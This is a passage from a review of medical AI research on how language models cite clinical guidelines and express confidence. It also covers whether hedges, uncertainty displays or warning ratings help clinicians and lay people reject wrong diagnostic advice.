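| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
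| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted a guideline, but its quotes fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Nearly all the rest had partial support. For example, a quote might show that a guideline recommends a drug but omit the dose or type of patient mentioned in the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that the model had already read, they usually found text that supported the whole claim (last column), so the model had often made a justified claim but quoted too little text to support it.

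The test favoured the models because its questions came from the guidelines themselves. It also measured support for general statements about treatment, which can be fully supported and still be the wrong advice for a particular patient. Models that search the open web may do worse. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that half or more of a model's responses to medical questions were not fully supported by the web pages it cited.

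A model that supplies references from memory can also make them up. Carl and colleagues found that 28% of ChatGPT's citations in their urology cases did not exist or were outdated. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on passages of biomedical text and found that the references they generated were still unreliable. The same researchers had earlier flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published papers, including 18 of the 30 in an article on urinary surgery.

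A physician who looks up an invented reference will usually find that it does not exist. A real quote that supports only part of a claim is harder to catch, because it is accurate, comes from a reputable guideline and concerns the right disease. The recent models that Zhang and colleagues tested produced such quotes far more often than misquotations, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that similar citations misled their physicians.

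## Whether a model's stated confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones

Percentages like those shown to the students in Wuhan, and warnings based on a model's confidence, can help only if the confidence tends to be lower when the diagnosis is wrong. Newer models' ratings of their own confidence often seem not to meet this condition. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, although many of the diagnoses were wrong. Other measures of confidence have been better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but mostly on multiple-choice exam questions.

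### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack in a man who actually has an aortic dissection, and his doctor wants to know how far to trust the diagnosis. Software can estimate the model's confidence in three ways.

The software can ask the model to rate its confidence in a diagnosis from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and doctors can understand the result. But the model generates the rating in the same way as any other text, and answers rated 90 are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

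**Reading token probabilities.** Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and calculate a probability for each possible next token. If the doctor offers heart attack as option A and dissection as option B, the software can look up the probability of the letter the model chose. That might be 62% even if the model then writes that it is 95% sure. The method is harder to use when the model names a disease in its own words, because the probability is split between "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and other wordings. Some companies also don't provide the probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5.

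**Sampling several answers.** The software asks the same question perhaps 15 times, with some randomness in the output. If 11 answers are heart attack, three are dissection and one is a blood clot in the lung, the agreement is 11 out of 15, or 73%. This costs more, and a person or another model has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent. A model that always mistakes this pattern for a heart attack will make the same mistake 15 times. (Taking ratings from several different models is one way to try to avoid this problem.)

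In 2024, Savage and colleagues compared the three methods on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, all now several generations old. Agreement between samples best separated right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.68 to 0.79. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

Later studies disagree about which method is best. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 American exam questions. For every model, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the AUC was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence. But in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026),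 stated confidence beat both token probabilities and agreement between samples on two of three datasets. It did poorly only on the exam questions, where agreement was best. Agreement can also be misleading. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of their time often gave consistent answers to clinical problems they got wrong.

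### Good calibration with poor discrimination

Researchers often summarise calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model can have an error of zero even if all its answers fall into one group.

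For example, two invented models each diagnose 100 cases and get 80 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B, more confident answers | 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| B, less confident answers | 57.5% | 40 | 23 | 17 |

Both models have a calibration error of zero, but model A has an AUC of only 0.5. Model B has an AUC of about 0.78, and a doctor who double-checked its 40 less confident answers would see 17 of its 20 mistakes.

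GPT-4o fell between the two in Bentegeac and colleagues' test. It got 89% of the questions right and usually stated a confidence of around 90%, so its calibration error was below 10%. However, its AUC was a mediocre 0.70.

Scores can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. The agreement scores that discriminated best in Savage and colleagues' study were badly calibrated because nearly all of them fell between 0.8 and 1. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A hospital with enough past cases could work out how often the model was right at each score and show doctors that percentage instead. This conversion couldn't make model A's confidence separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, because model A gives the same number every time.

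A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular fields. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had average calibration errors of only about 6 percentage points. Across all six models, the average error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. The result for skin questions is encouraging, but a low calibration error doesn't show that the models were less confident when they were wrong.

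### How recent models rate their own diagnoses

Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 written cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Each model gave a 4 or 5 to between 96% and 99% of its leading diagnoses. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 99.4%, but its leading diagnosis was right in only 43.4% of the cases adapted from exam questions. The scoring was strict about the name of the disease, so the true accuracy was probably somewhat higher. Even so, the model must have given a 4 or 5 to nearly all of its wrong leading diagnoses.

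A rating of 4 instead of 5 could still be a sign that a diagnosis is wrong, but it seems to be a weak one. For six of the models, Manoranjan and colleagues compared the ratings with token probabilities. The average rating was 4.6 for the 20% of leading diagnoses with the lowest token probabilities and 4.9 for the 20% with the highest. They did not report how well the ratings predicted whether a diagnosis was right.

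The models also dropped many diagnoses that they had given the top confidence rating of 5. When a simulated patient expressed vague doubts over three turns, without naming another disease or adding facts, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 42.0% of these diagnoses and GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 61.6%. The researchers had turned off the models' optional reasoning, which might have affected these results.

Older models' stated confidence also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on medical images. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher when it was wrong (65.4) than when it was right (56.1).

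### Confidence when information is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether five models become less confident when warned that clinical details might be missing. They gave the models 500 medical exam questions, adding warnings to some. The warnings hardly changed the models' confidence; with the strongest one, GPT-4o's average fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers regard this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but they had not removed any details and accuracy hardly changed, so the models had little reason to lower their confidence.

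In a second test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong options 80.8% of the time. Its average confidence fell, but only from 80.9% to 69.1%, and the share of questions it answered wrongly with high confidence rose from 3.4% to 18.6%. GPT-4o chose a wrong option less often (61.8%), but its average confidence stayed at 86.3%.

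This test removed the correct answer but kept all the information about the patient, so a model could reasonably treat the facts as sufficient and choose the closest remaining option. The result is more relevant to ranked lists that omit the right diagnosis, because it suggests that the model's confidence would only weakly signal the omission to doctors.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, did remove clinical information. The study used 45 vignettes of patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer's disease or depression, and some vignettes left out details such as cognitive test results. The model, gpt-4.1-nano, was less confident when details were missing. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.876, far above what Bentegeac and colleagues found for any model.

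However, the AUC depends on only seven wrong answers out of 108. Five of them came from Alzheimer's cases with conflicting evidence, where the model was right 44.4% of the time with an average confidence of 72.8%. It was slightly less confident (71.1%) in a group of depression cases with missing details, but got all of them right. A warning based on the model's confidence would therefore have worked poorly on these Alzheimer's cases, where doctors most needed one.

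Results from real patients are worse, though they come from old models. In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) gave two models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked for the probability that each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. The average AUC was 0.50 with token probabilities and 0.51 with stated percentages, which is no better than guessing. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records did better, so the records contained useful information. But the language models had to work from long lists of measurements, and estimating the probability of a given disease is a different task from a model judging whether its own diagnosis is right.

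### Models built to return probabilities

The most promising recent results come from decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 1,273 American exam questions and reported AUCs from 0.766 to 0.901.

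Models that stated the same confidence had different error rates. When a model called JEV gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong in 15 of 877 cases (1.7%). At that confidence level, Solar Decide Flash was wrong in 96 of 752 cases (12.8%). A hospital would therefore have to choose a separate confidence cut-off for each model.

With JEV, a warning on every answer below 90% confidence would mark 134 of its 149 wrong answers and 262 of its 1,124 right ones (calculated from the paper's counts). That separates right answers from wrong ones well, but the models only had to choose from four options, one of which was always right, and a doctor with a new patient has no such list. The questions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The best decision model was also less accurate than the best ordinary language model, with 89.1% of the questions right compared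 with 96.9%. Freyer and colleagues did not test how well the ordinary models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### What a warning gains and costs

A fairly informative warning can still do harm by making clinicians reject right diagnoses. In an invented example, a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a warning appears on 12 of the wrong diagnoses and 24 of the right ones. Clinicians adopt 60% of wrong diagnoses and 90% of right ones when there is no warning, but only 40% and 75% when there is one. On average, the warnings stop clinicians from adopting 2.4 wrong diagnoses and 3.6 right ones.

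| | Model wrong (20 cases) | Model right (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted if no answers have warnings | 20 × 0.60 = 12 | 80 × 0.90 = 72 |
| Adopted if some answers have warnings | (12 × 0.40) + (8 × 0.60) = 9.6 | (24 × 0.75) + (56 × 0.90) = 68.4 |
| Change | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The warning prevents clinicians from adopting 2.4 wrong diagnoses, but it also makes them decline 3.6 right ones. These figures don't measure how many patients end up with a wrong diagnosis, because a clinician who declines a right diagnosis may still reach it alone, and one who declines a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

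Suppose clinicians who reject the model's answer because of the warning have a chance *p* of finding the right diagnosis themselves, whether or not the model was right. The warning then adds 2.4*p* right diagnoses and loses 3.6(1 − *p*), so it improves accuracy only if *p* is above 60%. That is hard to reach in difficult cases unless the warning leads the clinician to order a test or ask a colleague.

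An uninformative warning would also reduce the number of wrong diagnoses that clinicians adopt. If it marked 36 answers at random, about 7.2 would be wrong and 28.8 right. Clinicians would adopt about 1.4 fewer wrong diagnoses and 4.3 fewer right ones, only because the warning made them more sceptical. An experiment that counts only the wrong diagnoses clinicians adopt could therefore make a useless warning look helpful.

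With better discrimination, a warning prevents more wrong adoptions and fewer right ones. Bentegeac and colleagues' results imply that a warning set at the best cut-off for GPT-4o's token probabilities would mark 87% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones. With the same invented clinicians, adopted wrong diagnoses would fall by 3.5 and adopted right ones by 2.5. The warning would then improve accuracy if *p* was above about 42%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its performance on the same questions.

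The example also assumes that clinicians keep heeding the warnings. Two-thirds of the marked answers in the original example are right, so clinicians might learn to ignore the warnings, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

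## Hedged wording and highlighted uncertainty

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is the simplest warning an answer can include. The best-known evidence on whether hedges work comes from lay people, not clinicians. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw hedges accepted fewer wrong answers to medical questions, but still accepted them more often than people without AI reached them on their own. In a newer experiment, marking the uncertain words in an answer made lay people agree with it more. Two studies of clinicians are related, but neither tested hedged text from a language model.

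### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim and colleagues recruited 404 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and could search the internet throughout. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- **No AI.** These 114 people worked without any AI answers.
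- **No hedges.** These 104 people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources.
- **First-person hedges.** These 92 people saw the same answers, but half of them began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- **Impersonal hedges.** For these 94 people, half of the answers began with words such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose four questions that Copilot had answered correctly and four it had answered wrongly, and changed only the opening words of the answers to add a hedge.

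People who saw AI answers without hedges were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those who had no AI. Accuracy was significantly higher with first-person hedges (72.8%) than with unhedged answers, but not with impersonal hedges (67.9%).

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. For the group without AI, it shows how often they reached that answer independently.

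| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

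Without hedges, seeing a wrong answer nearly doubled the share of people who gave it, from 35.3% to 67.0%. In the first-person group, that share averaged about 52% across wrong answers with and without a hedge, so hedges removed a little under half of the increase. About half the participants still agreed with a wrong answer when it followed a hedge.

The comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory. Kim and colleagues had not registered it in advance, and it depends on only four questions of each kind. One of the planned analyses is less favourable to hedges. In the first-person group, people answered 75.7% of the questions correctly when the model's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar in the impersonal group (70.3% and 69.4%).

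Part of the first-person group's advantage came from answers without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, people in this group agreed with them 56.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made them check the other answers more carefully, or the groups may have differed by chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters because only first-person hedges significantly affected agreement and accuracy when they compared whole groups. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, and the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more on the answers where it appeared. The clearest difference was in how much people wanted to use the system, rated 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones. A developer who wants people to keep using a product therefore has a reason to avoid first-person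 hedges, even if they work slightly better.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random so that their results would not depend on one way of estimating a model's uncertainty. Because a hedge was equally likely to appear on a right or a wrong answer, it could improve accuracy only by making participants look into the question themselves.

There is some evidence that hedges led people to check answers more carefully. In the first-person group, the share of people who reported relying on their own internet search rose from 23.0% for answers without a hedge to 34.1% for answers with one. In the impersonal group, people spent longer on questions when the answer had a hedge. In a six-person pilot with trivia questions by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), people opened the cited source for 70% of answers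 with a hedge and 30% of those without.

Whether random hedges help overall depends on how often the model is right. According to the table, a first-person hedge lowered agreement by 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and by 3.0 points when it was right, so random first-person hedges raise accuracy only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered agreement by 15.2 and 11.7 points, the limit is about 57%. Both limits are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, which is below both limits. The best language model in Freyer and colleagues' test got 96.9% of medical exam questions right, and adding random hedges to answers that accurate would probably do more harm than good.

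Hedges would help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, but hedges based on models' own confidence ratings often don't. Suppose hedges replaced the warnings in the earlier example, and so appeared on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. If people responded as they did to first-person hedges, they would reject about 1.0 more wrong answers and 0.7 more right ones. With impersonal hedges, they would reject 1.8 more wrong answers but 2.8 more right ones.

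Yes-or-no questions also make hedges look more useful than they would be in diagnosis. A person who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of heart attack still has to think of the correct one, such as aortic dissection. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who rejected a wrong step-by-step answer reached a correct diagnosis less than half the time. If 40% of such rejections led to a correct diagnosis, first-person hedges added at random would raise accuracy only with a model that was right less than about 53% of the time.

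### Marking the whole answer, a step or a word

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all of it, though some parts may be much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are uncertain. They recruited 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. As in Kim and colleagues' study, participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that got four of them right.

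GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers. Every group of 48 people saw the same text, and three of the four groups also saw one of these displays:

- **Whole answer.** A bar showed a single percentage for the model's uncertainty, which the model had stated itself.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words.** Red shading marked uncertain words, with darker red for those to which the model had given a lower probability.

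For the man with the torn aorta, the first display might show 30% uncertainty for the diagnosis of heart attack. The diagram might show 10% uncertainty for the argument that sweating suggests a heart attack and 60% for the argument that the arm pressures do not matter. The third display might show the word "coronary" in dark red in an otherwise pale paragraph.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy |
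|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking words raised overall agreement by 5.6 points, with similar increases for right and wrong answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. In a second set of estimates in the paper, marking words raised agreement with wrong answers from 47.2% to 58.3%, so the size of that increase is unclear. The overall increase was only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared three displays on about ten outcomes, so at least one comparison was fairly likely to reach significance by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that marking words is dangerous.

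Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level uncertainty marks provide local reassurance. Once a model has written "heart", the word "attack" is almost certain to come next, so it gets little red shading. The sentences defending a wrong diagnosis may also contain very little red, and a reader could take this as a sign that the argument is sound. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others described it as visual noise.

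People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked outside sources less often than those who saw no uncertainty. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. This did not measurably lower accuracy, but outside checking may not have helped much with such difficult questions. Accuracy could fall more if a doctor did not check a guideline because the diagram seemed thorough.

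The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and their numbers came from different methods. The numbers for answers and steps came from the model's stated uncertainty, while the word marks came from token probabilities. The researchers reasonably argue that this setup reflects how such tools work in practice, but a clearer diagram or a better source of numbers might have changed the results.

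A percentage for the whole answer did not reduce agreement with wrong answers, although hedges had done so for Kim and colleagues. This may be because people respond more to words than to numbers. Also, every answer had a percentage, whereas only half of Kim and colleagues' answers had a hedge, which may have made the hedged ones stand out. Participants in the newer study were also more sceptical to begin with. Without any display of uncertainty, they agreed with about half of the wrong answers, compared with two-thirds in the earlier experiment. The questions and participants differed, but a warning adds less if people already know that chatbots make mistakes.

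### Two studies of clinicians

Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to an image classifier's stated confidence. They have also shown clinicians wrong text from a language model, but without varying the model's stated confidence. The table compares each of these studies with the two experiments on laypeople.

| Study | Participants | Language model wrote the advice | Varied stated uncertainty | Separate results for wrong advice |
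|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 404 lay people | Yes | Yes, at random | Yes |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 lay people | Yes | Yes, between groups | Yes |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | No | Yes, in a fixed order | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | Yes | No | Yes |

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to judge whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The clinicians judged ten images without help and ten with a classifier's suggestion. In three further rounds of ten, they also saw the classifier's probability for each option, and in the last two they saw the location of the suspected tumour as well. The classifier was right 81% of the time in testing.

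In one study, researchers classed an AI suggestion as low-confidence if its highest probability was under 90%. Clinicians agreed less with low-confidence suggestions than with suggestions that had no probabilities (by 0.19 points on a five-point scale). They also trusted them less and took longer to decide. High confidence raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says it substantially increased trust.

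The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and lowered accuracy. This is probably a mistake. In the paper's results, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, marked as significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with low confidence, marked as far from significant (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first. If the two p-values are swapped, both estimates have a standard error of about 3.7 points, as expected from similar numbers of images. The significant result would then be that clinicians were less accurate when the classifier's confidence was low, perhaps because those images were harder.

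Harder images could also explain why clinicians agreed less with low-confidence suggestions. Rezaeian and colleagues did not show the same image with different confidence percentages, so clinicians may have responded to a blurred tumour or an implausible suggestion instead of the number. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness may also have affected the results. Because the researchers did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, lower agreement could mean that clinicians rejected more errors, more correct diagnoses, or both.

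Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. A physician had checked the cases and recommendations beforehand.

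Participants accepted 568 of the 680 right recommendations (84%) and 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%), even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.

This study is a useful warning about how often health workers may accept wrong text from a language model, but it doesn't show what effect hedging would have. The described design includes no statement of confidence. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how many participants would have made the same mistakes unaided. Most participants were nurses, whose work involves assessing patients but not usually making the final diagnosis. The panel company did not give the researchers independent proof of anyone's profession.

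Participants rated their trust about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hedge could likewise make clinicians report less trust without making them reject the answer.

### How clinicians might respond to hedges

The most obvious difference between clinicians and the lay participants is prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues did not ask for a first answer because they chose questions that they did not expect anyone to answer unaided. A physician usually has her own view. If she correctly suspects a dissection and the model suggests a heart attack, "I'm not sure" makes it easier for her to keep her diagnosis, which would raise relative self-reliance. If she is wrong and the model is right, the same words may stop her from switching, which would lower relative AI reliance. Neither lay experiment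 can show how large these effects would be.

A doctor's knowledge also affects how she responds when a hedge creates doubt. A specialist may know which test would settle the question, while a doctor outside her field may only become less sure. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The trainees described checking answers against guidelines and their own expertise. One said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Others thought general practitioners were especially easy to influence, because they cover so many subjects and often have no senior colleague nearby to ask.

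Seven of the 17 trainees said that plausible-sounding answers could lead doctors to adopt suggestions uncritically, and three acknowledged that this had nearly happened to them or that AI had strongly influenced them. One of them described relying on answers because they were so elaborate. These are the impressions of a small group of volunteers, and Dreher and colleagues did not measure how often the trainees followed wrong advice. But they suggest that a hedge may not stop doctors from relying on a fluent answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge changed only the first few words, and the rest of the answer was as fluent as it was without the hedge. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure" and then four confident sentences about a blocked artery may remember those sentences and forget the hedge.

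Doctors also hedge in their own work. A radiologist may write that a scan "cannot exclude" a small tumour, and a colleague will often read this as routine caution. Clinicians might therefore take a model's hedge less seriously than lay people do. They might also interpret it better, since they are used to acting on uncertain information. Neither of the clinician studies tested these possibilities.

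A more specific hedge might be more useful to doctors. "I'm not sure, because the blood pressure differs between his arms" gives the doctor a finding to check and may remind her of dissection, whereas "I'm not sure, but this looks most like a heart attack" only gives her a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues tested general hedges, so their results may underestimate how much a specific one could help a doctor with the knowledge to use it.

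The greatest practical danger may be that constant hedging gives doctors good reason to stop checking. If a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and hedges every answer, 80 of the hedges are on correct answers, and a doctor who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong. If the model hedges only 24 answers and 12 of those are wrong, she will find an error half the time, so she has good reason to keep checking.

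Some of Kim and colleagues' participants were already inclined to dismiss hedges. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, most of those who saw hedges gave reasons that would justify checking, such as conflicting information. But a few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, or that the AI had been told not to give medical advice without a caveat. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has no reason to examine that answer more closely than any other. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants also became less willing to use the AI's stated certainty, after noticing that it did not always match the quality of the answers.

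Neither experiment lasted long enough to test whether people become habituated to hedges. Participants saw eight answers, and Kim and colleagues told them only at the end that some had been wrong. A clinical trial could use Choudhury and colleagues' feedback design and run for many more cases. One group would see hedges on every answer, another on the least certain answers, and a third on none. If clinicians learn to ignore routine hedges, the group that sees them on every answer should reject fewer wrong diagnoses as the trial goes on, compared with the group that sees none.

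## Physicians shown a warning rating computed by other models

Unlike those two clinician studies, a trial in Pakistan attached a warning to text from a language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT's advice on six vignettes, with planted errors in three. One group also saw a rating of each piece of advice, averaged from three language models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't. The warning probably helped in this trial, but it is much less certain whether it would help with mistakes that models make on their own.

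The same team, based at Lahore University of Management Sciences, had already run a trial to measure how much wrong advice lowers physicians' scores.

### Wrong advice and physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's advice as well as conventional resources.

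The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unmodified, error-free advice. The other 22 received advice with deliberate errors on three of the six vignettes. The advice consisted of differential diagnoses, according to a copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials. Another copy, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

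| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes where both groups had sound advice, so they understate the gap on the three where one group's advice was flawed. If the groups did equally well with sound advice and all six vignettes were equally hard, physicians given flawed advice would have been right in about 62% of the affected cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians given flawed advice never saw the errors. The gap was probably larger among those who read the advice.

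The trial's abstract attributes the gap to automation bias, but no physician in the trial worked without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, as in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, and is better read as an upper limit on the harm. It is also based on only three errors.

Both groups received advice in the same form, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the accompanying text. Wrong advice can have a large effect without any text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category from a standard scale. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

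Every participant in the Lahore study had AI training, so the result can't show whether the training helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also enrolled only people with AI training. To measure how a course affects automation bias, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give everyone the same wrong advice.

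A course on model errors may have only a modest effect. It can give a doctor a reason to check a model's answer, but it doesn't teach her the medicine she needs to do so, such as that a difference in blood pressure between the arms suggests a torn aorta. In the mammogram experiment, readers with more experience of the images lost less accuracy, but even the most experienced lost a lot.

### How the rating worked

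In the second trial, physicians again decided for themselves whether to consult the advice, which now came from ChatGPT-5.1. They opened a panel on the screen to read it. One group saw the advice as plain text. The other group saw two additions, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, at the top of the panel
- a numeric rating of the advice for that case, with a traffic-light colour

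The trial's registry record, as copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 as the models that would produce the ratings. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only the other two were independent of it. Each model would output its confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour. The rating would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

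The table applies this rule to four invented cases, with an invented benchmark accuracy of 90%.

| Advice | Ratings from the three models | Average | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the models are fairly sure | 98%, 95%, 92% | 95% | Orange |
| Right, but the case is unusual | 88%, 87%, 86% | 87% | Red |
| Wrong, and one model gives a low rating | 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| Wrong, and all three models make the same mistake | 97%, 95%, 93% | 95% | Orange |

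Green requires complete certainty from all three models, so even correct advice would usually be rated orange. The average also hides useful information. In the third case, a doctor would probably like to know why one model strongly disagrees with the other two, but she sees only "75%" and a red light.

The cut-off is ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so a better model would produce more red lights on right answers unless the ratings rose too. If that accuracy were 97% instead of 90%, the first case would also turn red, even though the advice was the same. The rule compares how sure three models are about one recommendation with how often ChatGPT was right on exam questions or similar data, and these numbers are comparable only if the ratings are well calibrated.

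### What the 7.6 points could mean

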